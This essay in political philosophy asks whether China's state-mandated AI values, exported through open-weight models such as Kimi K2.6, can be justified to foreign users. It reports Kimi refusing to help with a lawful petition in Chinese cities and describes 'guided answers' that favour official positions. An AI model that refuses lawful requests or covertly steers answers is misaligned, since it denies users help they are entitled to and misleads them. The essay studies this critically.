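# State-mandated values in exported open-weight AI models and the limits of self-determination

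## What the dispute is about and the argument in outline

China requires AI services offered to its public to uphold values set by the state. Chinese companies also publish many of their AI models for anyone in the world to download, run and alter. People who live outside China and have no part in its politics may therefore use systems partly shaped by its government's requirements. Whether the Chinese state can justify that influence is a question of political philosophy, but the answer depends on some technical facts about how companies make and distribute models.

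Kimi is a family of large language models (programs that produce text in reply to a user's request) from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one version, Kimi K2.6, a request from an "ordinary citizen" for help with a peaceful, lawful petition about the government's campaign-finance rules. Residents would sign at tables in two cities at the same hour. When the cities were Ottawa and Calgary, Kimi agreed and supplied a practical framework for organising the petition. Liu and colleagues then changed only the cities, to Dalian and Xiamen, and the government, from Canadian to Chinese. Kimi declined to help, pointed the user to official channels instead, and added that citizens in China may express their opinions "in accordance with the law".

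The pair comes from a larger experiment on political refusals, and on its own it proves little. Liu and colleagues observed what the model did, but they do not claim to know when in its development the difference arose or whether Chinese regulation caused it. The pair still illustrates the dispute. The person asking about Dalian might be a student in Nairobi writing about Chinese civic life, or a Canadian whose cousin wants to start a petition. If the model refuses either of them, a restriction that may make sense as part of how China governs itself is affecting someone China does not govern.

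### How a model is made and passed on

Whether she meets it depends on where the refusal is in the system. A language model consists mostly of numbers. It processes text through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Together, the weights determine the model's output for any given input. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion of these adjustable numbers, or parameters, according to the *Kimi K2.6* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them slightly whenever the model's output misses the target.

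The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes in detail the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and a command of language but does not yet behave much like a helpful assistant. Developers choose and clean the material beforehand. If they leave out most of what people have written about an event, the model has little material to learn about it from.

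Developers then shape the base model's behaviour through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards some and penalises others. In one common version, the scores reflect the preferences of human raters. Developers would normally teach a model what to decline during post-training. If the scores favour answers that decline requests to organise petitions in Chinese cities, the model becomes more likely to decline such requests, probably even when they are worded in ways no rater saw.

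The same methods can produce both refusals, which decline to answer or help, and guided answers, which do answer but favour an official position through selection, framing or falsehood. A user can see a refusal, but may not realise that anything is missing from a guided answer. Kimi's reply about Dalian was a refusal with some guidance, since it also steered the user towards approved channels.

Both stages of training change the same weights, so there is no separate list of forbidden subjects for a user to find and delete. When a company offers a model to the public, however, it places the model inside a larger system, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and often a separate filter that checks what users send or what the model produces and blocks some of it. A filter that runs on the provider's own servers is a service filter. It is not part of the weights and is not included when someone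 downloads them.

Liu and colleagues sent their requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another company's servers. The refusal could therefore have come from the model's weights, from something Moonshot AI had placed around the model, or from both, and Liu and colleagues state that their experiments cannot separate these layers. If a service filter alone was responsible, the student in Nairobi could get help with the petition by downloading Kimi K2.6 and running it on rented machines, but if the refusal is in the weights, the downloaded copy would refuse too.

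She can download the model because it is open-weight, which means anyone may obtain its trained parameters, run them and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually doesn't release the training data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, stresses that users can run such a model outside the developer's own app and API, adapt it to new purposes and keep control of their data.

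Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down but cannot delete the copies people have already saved, and a developer who fixes a fault cannot make anyone install the fix. Moonshot AI has since published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3 (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Existing copies of K2.6 will still handle petitions as they did before, however K3 handles them.

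A hospital, a translation company or a hobbyist can change the released weights by continuing the training on their own material, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. This is also fine-tuning, and the result is a derivative model. Its maker may want better legal drafting or support for a language that the original handled badly, and may never think about Chinese politics. The original model's political behaviour might survive unchanged, weaken by accident, or disappear because the maker set out to remove it.

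Distillation is another way to pass on behaviour, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek used worked reasoning from its R1 model to train smaller models, some built on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and some on Llama from the American company Meta. Training the student does not require the teacher's weights, so even a model whose weights are never released can be a teacher. What the student learns depends largely on which outputs the developer collects. A broad sample of conversations might contain many refusals about petitions, for example, while a set of solved equations would contain none.

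### The mandate and its defence

A value mandate is a legal requirement that AI output conform to values or positions set by the state. China is the leading case. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services open to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official code. Such a mandate can affect foreigners without mentioning them or ordering any export, as a by-product of how companies work. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that when Chinese developers build a model for legal use at home, content restrictions shape the work from data collection and cleaning through pretraining and fine-tuning. These stages determine the model's weights, so a company that publishes the same weights worldwide also exports any effects the mandate had on them, whether or not the state has any interest in the export.

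One defense of a value mandate is that its values are true or that they keep the peace. Another appeals to collective self-determination, the claim of a people to govern its own common life without outside control. Large numbers of people now ask AI systems about history, law and politics, and some set of values will shape the answers whatever the state does. If the state sets none, the choice falls to the developers, who may be foreign companies that nobody in the country elected. A people may decide through its institutions what its schools teach and what its broadcasters may air, and on this view it may also decide which values shape those answers.

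This defence is appealing because it does not require anyone abroad to admire the values. A Canadian can think the core socialist values are mistaken and still accept that the choice to adopt or reject them belongs to people in China, much as she would expect foreigners to let Canadian voters make their own mistakes. But because the defence rests on whose choice it is, and not on whether the choice is good, it raises a question about the people for whom the choice is made. The argument below starts from that question.

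### The argument in four premises

1. A state may set the values of AI systems because a people has a right to govern its own common life.
2. That right gives authority only over the people's own members and those living under its law.
3. The mandated values reach outsiders through exported weights.
4. That reach affects outsiders in ways that must be justified to them.

Conclusion: self-determination cannot justify the mandate's effects on outsiders.

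In this report, an outsider is a person who is neither a member of the state that issued the mandate nor living under its law. If China issued the mandate, a Canadian living in Ottawa is an outsider. A Canadian working in Shanghai is not, because they live under Chinese law, and neither is a Chinese citizen who has settled in Ottawa, because they are still a member of the Chinese state.

Premises 1 and 2 are moral claims. Premise 1 is the defender's own starting point, accepted here to see what follows from it. It combines two separable claims: that a people has such a right, and that its state is entitled to exercise the right on its behalf. Many critics of the Chinese government would deny the second claim. They can still reach the conclusion, and in fewer steps, because if self-determination does not support the mandate even in China, it can hardly support the mandate's effects in Canada.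 The argument will most interest someone who accepts premise 1 and expects it to justify those effects everywhere.

Premise 2 is the argument's main moral claim. It rests on the idea that every people can claim the right to self-determination. If that right let one people set the terms of another's common life, it would permit the outside control it exists to prevent. A defender can reply that self-government always affects people abroad, and that the right would be worthless if any such effect voided it. That reply has force, so premise 2 must be read as limiting whom the right gives authority over, not as forbidding every act that affects foreigners.

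Premise 3 is factual and depends on four conditions: the legal requirement must influence how developers train their models, that influence must be in the weights and not only in a service filter, people abroad must use those weights, and the influence must survive any changes they make to the model before using it. If any condition failed, the mandate's effects would stop at that point, and the conclusion could still be true in principle but apply to almost nothing. The petition case cannot settle even the second condition, for the reason Liu and colleagues give.

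Premise 4 combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is that the exported values affect what outsiders can find out, write or get help with. The moral claim is that this is the kind of effect for which someone owes them a justification. Some effects on outsiders don't require one. If a country develops a taste for coffee and prices rise elsewhere, few people think it owes foreign coffee drinkers an explanation, but most think a country owes one to its neighbours downstream if it lets its factories pollute a river that crosses the border.

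It is not obvious which side the petition belongs on. The student in Nairobi who wants help with a petition in Dalian can use another model, and nobody made her choose Kimi. The subject is also Chinese politics, so a defender may say that the restriction concerns China's common life even when the person asking is in Kenya. But the refusal limits her inquiry and her writing, which she carries out in her own country under its laws. The subject is in one country and the person is in another, and premise 2 is about persons. Whether this is enough to support premise 4 as well is a separate question, and the option of using another model is the more serious difficulty for that premise.

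The conclusion is only that self-determination does not justify the mandate's effects abroad. Other grounds might justify them, such as the user's own decision to download the model or the benefit of having a capable system free of charge. The conclusion does not imply that Moonshot AI wrongs anyone by publishing its weights, or that any government should keep them out. It also leaves open whether the mandate is justified at home. Someone who accepts all four premises may hold that China is entitled to restrict help with petitions in Dalian, or that the restriction wrongs the people of Dalian more than it could wrong anyone in Nairobi.

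## Self-determination and the people it can speak for

Nearly every government endorses the right of peoples to self-determination, but philosophers justify it in different ways. The differences matter to premises 1 and 2, because a right extends only as far as its justification. One justification is that foreigners tend to govern a people badly, in which case a kind and competent foreign ruler might be acceptable. Another is that a people's common life is theirs to shape. On that view the ruler's competence is irrelevant, and the right depends on who shares that life.

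### Why a people should decide for itself

Philosophers often test the right to self-determination on cases in which foreign rule would benefit people. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as every French citizen. Stilz still thinks something is wrong, and neither oppression nor exclusion from voting can explain it, because the Libyans have their rights and a say in the laws. A referendum on the annexation would not help if it covered both countries, because French voters could outvote the Libyans.

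Stilz explains this by describing citizens as "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits. On what she calls the associative view, a state has a claim to rule a population if it protects certain basic rights and if its citizens, by and large, actually affirm the cooperation that sustains it, such as obeying laws and paying taxes. Ireland elected members of the British House of Commons from 1801 until independence, but British governments never brought the Irish to affirm the union. The United States annexed Hawaii after American planters had overthrown its monarchy, but 93 per cent later voted for statehood, and Stilz concludes that this removed any reason to restore its independence.

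In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) imagines that Algerian revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but create a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in Algerian history and culture. Sweden could change this without annexation or violence by putting a chemical in the water supply that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of having lost anything. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better, but he is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical. He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them even though no individual Algerian chose them from a list of options. His argument rests on the right of individuals to live in a historic community and to work out its political forms among themselves. In a later essay, *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Charles Beitz, one of the critics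 Walzer was answering, identifies collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's view.

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) start from individual well-being. They observe that most people belong to what they call encompassing groups, whose culture affects everything from careers to marriage and which shape how members see themselves. When such a group lacks political power, others may persecute or neglect it, and its members suffer. Margalit and Raz therefore value self-government as a means to well-being, not for its own sake. They let the group judge whether it needs a state because its members are best placed to know. The right determines who decides, so a group's decision within the limits of that right is binding even if it is wrong.

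Altman and Wellman, in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, hold that only individuals matter in the end, but they assign the right of self-determination to citizens as a group, not to each citizen separately. A state has this right if it adequately protects the human rights of its own people and respects those of everyone else. They compare such a state to ordinary parents whose neighbours know more about education. The neighbours might make better decisions about the children's schooling, but they would wrong the parents by overruling them.

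These accounts all support the general claim in premise 1, since under each of them a people may make choices that others think are mistaken. None of them is about AI, but it is a small extension to count the political answers that millions of people receive from AI systems as part of a common life. Whether the Chinese state is entitled to exercise this right for its people is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on its lack of competitive elections.

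### Where the authority ends

None of these reasons would give the people of China authority over a student in Nairobi. For Margalit and Raz, self-government means that a group holds political power over itself and its own members. In Altman and Wellman's analogy, parents may make decisions for their own children, but not for the children next door. Walzer denies that foreigners may make their principles binding on another people, which rules out China doing so in Kenya just as it rules out Sweden doing so in Algeria. On Stilz's view, a state's claim to rule depends on the people whose cooperation sustains it. The student plays no part in that cooperation, so she has nothing to affirm or withhold.

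Someone who wants to reject premise 2 has one theory to turn to, an instrumentalist view that Stilz finds in the work of the philosopher Allen Buchanan. On this view, a state may rule a population because it does a credible job of protecting their basic human rights by means that respect those rights. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (Morales-Gálvez, 2021), an interview about her book *Territorial Sovereignty*, Stilz objects that if just government is enough, nothing obvious stops a well-run state from extending its rule to anyone it would govern well. Buchanan adds a ban on unjustly displacing a legitimate state, but Stilz finds no basis for it in his account of human rights. A defender of the mandate could accept that a state may extend its rule in this way and say that the mandate has authority wherever it does good. But that position would also permit benevolent colonialism,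 which few defenders of Chinese sovereignty will want to endorse.

A less drastic reply is that a petition in Dalian is China's business wherever its author lives. This has some support in Margalit and Raz, who extend self-government to all matters "concerning the group and its members". They also think that people's self-respect depends on others' respect for their group, so what foreigners write about China can matter to people there. This gives foreigners a reason not to denigrate a people, which a lawful petition doesn't do, but it doesn't give that people power over what foreigners write. If it did, Kenyans would have the same claim over what Chinese newspapers print about Kenya, and every people would have power over what others say about it.

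On Margalit and Raz's account, a shared culture does not extend the right to self-determination across borders, because the right applies only to a territory where the encompassing group forms a substantial majority. An encompassing group can include citizens of different states. A Canadian citizen who grew up in a Mandarin-speaking family in Vancouver might belong to one whose centre is in China, and share a culture with people in Xiamen, without coming under their political authority.

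A defender can accept all this and reply that nobody in Beijing claims authority over the student in Nairobi. The state made a rule for its own territory, a company published a product, and she chose to use it. On this view, self-determination is permission to govern at home without answering for the side effects. A country that changes its school curriculum may ruin a foreign textbook publisher, but it would be odd to say it had tried to rule the publisher.

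The strength of this reply depends on whether the permission has conditions. Altman and Wellman, like Stilz, require a state to respect outsiders' human rights. A model's refusal of one request probably does not violate a student's rights, because the student can still think, ask and publish. Margalit and Raz go further, holding that a group should consider the interests of others whom its decision affects, and that a new state must take measures against grave damage to other countries, for instance by agreeing to free trade or demilitarising a region. However, they are discussing the founding of states and leave aside what sovereignty entails afterwards, so applying their conditions to AI rules is an inference. Walzer opposes outside control of a country's constitutional arrangements but does not mean to rule out every effort by one state to influence another, and he admits that the line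 between control and influence is hard to draw.

### What a self-governing people owes outsiders

Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, argues that self-determination, properly understood, includes duties to outsiders. The more familiar concept is self-determination as non-interference, under which a group has sole authority over a sphere, normally a territory, and outsiders respect its self-determination by staying out of decisions about what happens there.

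Young finds this plausible, since autonomy includes running one's own affairs, but she has two objections. First, peoples share environments and economies, so a powerful people can dominate a weaker one without interfering in its government, by setting the conditions under which it has to act. In her example, the American government and private organisations based in the United States constrain what Mexicans can do, although Washington rarely tries to interfere in Mexico's internal processes. Second, the concept leaves a government free to dominate its own people, because outsiders must not interfere even when they can see it happening.

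Young's alternative, self-determination as non-domination, adapts the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of individual freedom. A self-determining people sets its own ends and pursues them within the limits of respect for, and cooperation with, the others it deals with. Outsiders should still normally leave it alone, but those who believe its actions harm them may claim a right to negotiate with it about those actions and the terms of their relationship. Self-governing peoples therefore need shared institutions, in which they have equal status, to settle such claims and deal with common problems. Through these institutions they may suspend non-interference to stop one people from dominating another, or some members of a people from dominating the rest. Weak or poor peoples should also receive enough support to govern themselves and negotiate effectively. Young calls this arrangement federalism.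 Her main application is a federation of small Israeli and Palestinian self-governing units, but she thinks the concept applies in principle to the whole world.

Kimi's refusal shows the difference. Under the principle of non-interference, Chinese AI rules are China's business, and a company that publishes its weights does not interfere with any foreign government, so Kenya has no grounds for complaint. But the principle only gives other states a reason to leave China's rules alone. It does not justify the effects on the student, and it would also protect a Kenyan decision to ban or retrain the model.

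If self-determination means non-domination, China owes a hearing to outsiders who think the mandate harms them. Young gives them a right to negotiate but no veto, so China could listen to the student, or to Kenya on her behalf, and still keep the mandate. It is also uncertain whether the refusal dominates anyone, because the student may well be able to choose another model, whereas Mexico can't choose another neighbour. This concept also lets outsiders object to domination inside China, which gives a defender of the mandate a separate reason to dislike it.

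In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013) derives similar duties from a theory of sovereignty. He compares the old conception of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and today's reality to owning a small flat in a crowded tower with two hundred families. Walzer had answered an earlier argument from interdependence by insisting that countries are still relatively self-enclosed, because local politics, more than anything else, determines what happens inside them. His examples, which include revolutionary Cuba and Iran, are good evidence about who shapes life within a country, but they do not show that its decisions have no effect on people elsewhere.

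In a comment in *AJIL Symposium*, McCrudden (2013) takes Benvenisti's article to be about how far states must consider the effects of their internal decisions on people outside their borders. A value mandate is one such decision. Benvenisti (2013), summarizing his article in the same symposium, calls governments trustees of humanity as well as of their own people, and gives three grounds. The first is self-determination, because peoples who exercise it only within their own borders lose control over the parts of their lives that foreign governments shape. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so governments must justify treating foreigners differently. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so governments must explain their exclusive use of part of it.

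Benvenisti derives some minimal duties from these grounds. A government must take foreigners' interests into account, give those it affects a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them where the state loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. Officials drafting a value mandate would then have to consider how a model built to comply might treat users abroad, and let foreign users and developers comment. If companies could satisfy the mandate just as well with service filters, officials would have to let them. China might not have to change anything if doing so meant a real loss at home, because governments may still give priority to their own citizens.

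The duties would bind the United States just as much, whether or not China reciprocated. Benvenisti knows that colonial powers often invoked humanity to excuse intervention, and he replies that the duties limit what a state may do and do not permit it to act in other countries. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2026) supports the theory by citing the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which uses the phrase "trustees of humanity". The opinion is modest support for a duty about AI, because the Court was discussing fairness between generations, and because greenhouse gases affect people who never chose to receive them, whereas a model reaches people only if someone downloads it.

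Premise 2 would still hold if Young and Benvenisti were both wrong, because it concerns only authority. If either is right, a defender can't assume that self-determination permits every side effect.

### A mandate without competitive elections

Many readers will have a more basic objection, to premise 1. China holds no competitive national elections, so the people who use its AI services could never vote out the government that imposed the mandate. On this view, the state imposes the mandate on the people, and calling it self-determination confuses the state with the people.

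In the fullest reply, Walzer argues that a community does not have to be deranged or incapable to produce an authoritarian government, which may reflect a widely shared outlook. He adds that no people ever chose its institutions freely, at a single moment, from all the possibilities. He concludes that foreigners should presume some "fit" between a people and its government unless the lack of one is radically apparent, as when the government massacres or enslaves its subjects. Altman and Wellman also deny that a legitimate state must be a democracy. Defenders of the Chinese system can add that citizens may consent to it through long acceptance, and that officials can represent them by consulting the public and responding to complaints.

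The philosophers who make this reply set some of its limits themselves. Walzer's presumption gives foreigners a reason not to send armies, but it is not evidence that the fit exists. On domestic legitimacy, he allows the argument that an undemocratic government cannot represent its community, whatever the citizens think. Altman and Wellman still require adequate protection of human rights. Stilz's test is whether citizens affirm their institutions, which they might do without elections, but their affirmation counts only if they can form and express political opinions. A value mandate makes this harder because it shapes the information people use to form opinions about the government, including the mandate itself. If people in Dalian approve of the mandate partly because their AI services steer them away from criticism of it, their approval is weak evidence that the mandate is their own.

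Accepting the objection does not weaken the argument, because a mandate that self-determination does not support in China gets no support from it abroad. Even if the mandate is the Chinese people's own act, it is not the act of anyone in Nairobi. Suppose China held free elections tomorrow and nine voters in ten backed the mandate. The student would have had no vote, and giving her one would solve little, because a much larger electorate elsewhere would outvote her and everyone else in her country. French votes solved little for the Libyans in Stilz's example for the same reason. Elections would greatly strengthen the case for the mandate in Dalian but not in Nairobi.

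### The Chinese government's own doctrine

A defender may rely on the Chinese government's account of sovereignty instead of these philosophers, but that account contains something close to premise 2. Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that each state may govern the internet within its borders and that other states should not interfere. In a speech at Wuzhen in December 2015, President Xi Jinping called for respect for each country's right to choose its own "model of cyber regulation".

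The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, applies similar ideas to AI. It says those who provide AI products to other countries should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI "for the purposes of manipulating public opinion" or to intervene in other countries' internal affairs.

Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that each country may choose its own rules for online information. Anyone who defends the mandate on that basis must also accept that China's choice does not determine the rules for Kenya. This is an argument from consistency, so it applies only to people who accept the doctrine, and a critic can make it without believing the doctrine is true.

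It is less clear that exporting a model like Kimi breaches these texts. The passage about public opinion condemns manipulation only when it is the purpose, so it does not cover the mandate's effects abroad if they are only a by-product of publishing the same weights everywhere. The passage about sovereignty and foreign law does not depend on purpose. But the company breaks Kenyan law only if Kenya has prohibited models that refuse political requests, and "respect" for sovereignty is too vague to demand much more. A refusal that spoils one student's essay also does not look like intervention in Kenya's internal affairs.

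A closer case would be a model that gave users in Manila a guided answer about waters that both China and the Philippines claim. The answer could affect how Filipinos judge their own government's policy, and if many of them used the model, the effect would begin to look like influence on public opinion. Officials would also find it harder to excuse the effect as unintended once they knew about it and could easily prevent it. Even then, knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it, and the Initiative's wording on public opinion covers only aims. Unintended influence therefore does not breach that wording, although it is hard to reconcile with the idea behind cyber sovereignty, that each country should settle such matters for itself.

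### Defences on other grounds

A value mandate may have defences that don't depend on self-determination, and the argument does not refute them. The simplest is that the mandated positions are true. If a model's account of a border dispute is correct, it is as correct in Nairobi as in Beijing, and nobody needs authority over a student in Nairobi to tell her so. To object, she would have to dispute the evidence. This defence is weaker for refusals, because a model that declines to help with a petition may assert nothing.

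Social stability could justify some refusals. Officials may fear that simultaneous gatherings in two cities will cause disorder, and think that a widely used AI service should not help organise them. To justify refusals abroad, they would need to show a link between a reply in Nairobi and disorder in Dalian. Such a link is possible, since someone in Nairobi can send a petition to Dalian in seconds, but it is an empirical claim that would be hard to support for a history lesson in a Kenyan school.

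Security is a stronger justification when the danger crosses borders. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer can defend the refusal to users anywhere by pointing to the people it protects, without claiming to speak for any nation.

The last defence is that users benefit. A translation company that could not otherwise afford a capable model may be much better off with Kimi, even if Kimi refuses to discuss petitions in Chinese cities. But although Kimi is clearly better than no model, that does not show that the refusal helps the company, or that the company would be worse off if the same model did not refuse.

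A defender who argues that the mandated positions are true or beneficial gives up the main attraction of self-determination, which was that nobody abroad had to admire the values. A critic in Ottawa can dispute truth and benefit on the merits, for Dalian as much as for Nairobi. Walzer's Algerian case is a further warning, since he assumed that the Swedes had the better values and still thought they should not put the chemical in the water. But the chemical would have remade a whole people without their knowledge. Someone who gets a refusal from Kimi keeps her own convictions and can take her petition elsewhere, so a defence based on truth or benefit has much less to overcome.

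## What Chinese rules require and where their legal force ends

China's rules on generative AI bind companies that serve the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a student in Nairobi. How much they influence the models she can download depends on what they require and how regulators test for compliance.

### The 2023 Measures

The core text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven Chinese central government agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued it jointly, and it took effect on 15 August that year. Article 2 limits it to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without serving that public are exempt. A Chinese laboratory that published its weights and never ran a chatbot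 for mainland users would probably be exempt too, although the text does not make clear whether publishing weights can itself count as a service.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a covered service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve general terms, among them patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, so most of the specific restrictions come from the list of banned content that follows. The list includes incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, incitement to separatism, and content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The Measures do not define "social stability", so a cautious company might worry about a request to gather signatures for a campaign finance petition in two cities at the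 same hour, even though the petition doesn't incite anyone to overthrow the system.

Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A general chatbot with a large audience would probably count as such a service.

None of these articles requires a company to put the values into a model's weights. Article 4 mentions algorithm design and the choice of training data, but only in its clause on discrimination. Article 14 comes closer, because a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it, and correct the problem by measures such as further training, which changes the model's weights.

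### From values to pass marks

The instruction to "uphold the core socialist values" is not specific enough for an engineer to build a model from. TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned it into something companies can measure in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document names 31 risks and tells providers how to assess their systems before filing. The first group of risks, headed as violations of the core socialist values, closely follows the banned list in Article 4.

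A national standard built on that document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both texts, and DeepSeek helped draft the second. The new standard keeps the main thresholds but moves some of them from the body to an appendix of reference methods.

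| What the provider checks | Pass mark | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content | Main text |
| At least 4,000 items of training data, checked by hand | At least 96% free of the listed risks | Reference appendix |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks | Main text |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
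| At least 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused | Reference appendix |

Under the last row, the questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by training its model to refuse every question about China. At least nine in ten of the model's sampled answers must also avoid faults such as harming the image of the state. Both texts call for accuracy, and neither calls for falsehoods. Still, a company that must limit both refusals and such faults has a reason to train its model to give guided answers.

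The definition of model-generated content bears on whether the effects are in the weights. TC260 defines it as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing, and the 2025 standard keeps this definition. Read literally, the 90 per cent test applies to the model itself, so a company could not pass it by adding a service filter to a model not trained to comply. Under both texts, providers are also to fix problems they find in operation through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2024 document, however, let a provider depart from a requirement if it proved that another measure achieved the same safety effect, and the provider could carry out the assessment itself. A company with a very good filter might have argued that its filter qualified.

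The 2025 standard drops two clauses from the 2024 document, which seems to loosen control. One barred providers from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, and the other required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. A third change could matter more abroad, because test questions must now cover every language that a service supports. If a chatbot for the mainland public also works in English, its provider has to test its political answers in English, which a student in Nairobi may well use to write to it.

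It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The texts are good evidence of the pressure on developers, but only tests of the models can show its effects.

### One model for two markets

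The Measures do not apply to a copy running on a rented machine in Nairobi. They also do not require Moonshot AI to decline a petition request that reaches its API from Ottawa. Article 22 counts an API as a way of providing a service, but the person in Ottawa is not part of the mainland public. A company could therefore obey Chinese law and still give users outside mainland China a model without the political training.

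Publishing a separate version for foreign users would mean producing, testing and maintaining two versions. The foreign version could also make its way back into China, where people could run private copies without a service's filters. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) suggests that officials probably do not fear that open models will help dissidents, mainly because of online identity checks and surveillance, but also because models have "some degree of political discipline" in their weights at release. If he is right, that discipline serves a domestic purpose even if nobody is considering users abroad.

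Chinese regulators can also set rules for the system around a model. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires a separate security module that checks output against a list of keywords and updates the list when the device is online. A company could in principle leave this module out of the copies it offers abroad. But the model must also pass a test of its direct output, so the company still has an incentive to train it to comply.

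Companies can adjust a model for release when they have reason to. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models after the government proposed to ban exports of such technology. The case concerns security rather than political values, and removing an ability is different from maintaining two versions of a model. Still, it suggests that companies respond quickly when the state shows an interest in what they export.

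### Jurisdiction, side effect or projection

A state's value mandate can affect people in other countries in three ways. The state may claim jurisdiction over them, asserting a right to decide what AI systems tell people in Kenya, for example. The mandate may reach them as a side effect of rules made for the home market. Or the state may deliberately project its values by promoting the export of models that carry them.

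Very little supports a claim of jurisdiction abroad. The Measures cover foreign services only when they reach the mainland. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator asks other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking. That limits what a Canadian company can offer in Dalian, but not in Ottawa. The rules do not cover all the territory China claims, since "mainland" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. TC260 defined generative AI services as those offered to the public within the People's Republic, and the 2025 standard drops that territorial limit, which gives some support to a wider reach. But the standard exists to support the filing system that the Measures set up for these services, and the Measures still apply only to the mainland.

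The case for a side effect rests on the companies' own motives. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, as saying that DeepSeek's success had shown how a company could become famous by releasing a model and then earn money from related services. Li added that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Webster adds that Chinese startups are short of advanced chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next model, so it helps them to publish models that can run on other people's machines.

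Alibaba's decisions about releasing weights also look commercially motivated. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models, and then, according to Ding and Anderson, unveiled its latest flagship without weights. A company exporting values for the state would have less reason to keep changing whether it publishes weights.

However, Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models, though it was not the only cause. Webster adds that the government could have stopped any of these releases and evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. The state therefore permits the effects abroad, even if they are a side effect. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) sets out five possible explanations for the releases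 and allows that several motives may operate at once.

### The evidence for projection

Party officials use the term "international communication" for presenting China's positions and image to foreign audiences, and Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on it in 2021. The leadership clearly wants to influence foreign opinion, and a capable model that foreigners consult about politics would be useful for that. But this does not show that officials plan to use models this way. An instruction to keep political training in exported weights to influence foreign readers, or an official's refusal to let a company remove it, would be much stronger evidence.

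State support for open source is weaker evidence, because governments can want open models for many reasons. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage open source. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that the American and Chinese AI action plans both call for developing open models.

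The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, with access to models taking the place of development loans. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that an institution able to distribute a resource can also ration it.

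In a June 2026 article cited by Cheung and Wang, the legal scholar Zhang Huibin and a colleague come closest to a theory of projection. They argue that countries which adopt Chinese open-weight models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them, and call this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang is a professor, not an official, and standards and governance norms are very different from what a model tells a user about petitions in Dalian. Still, the article shows that the idea of exporting rules through models circulates among people who advise on Chinese AI law.

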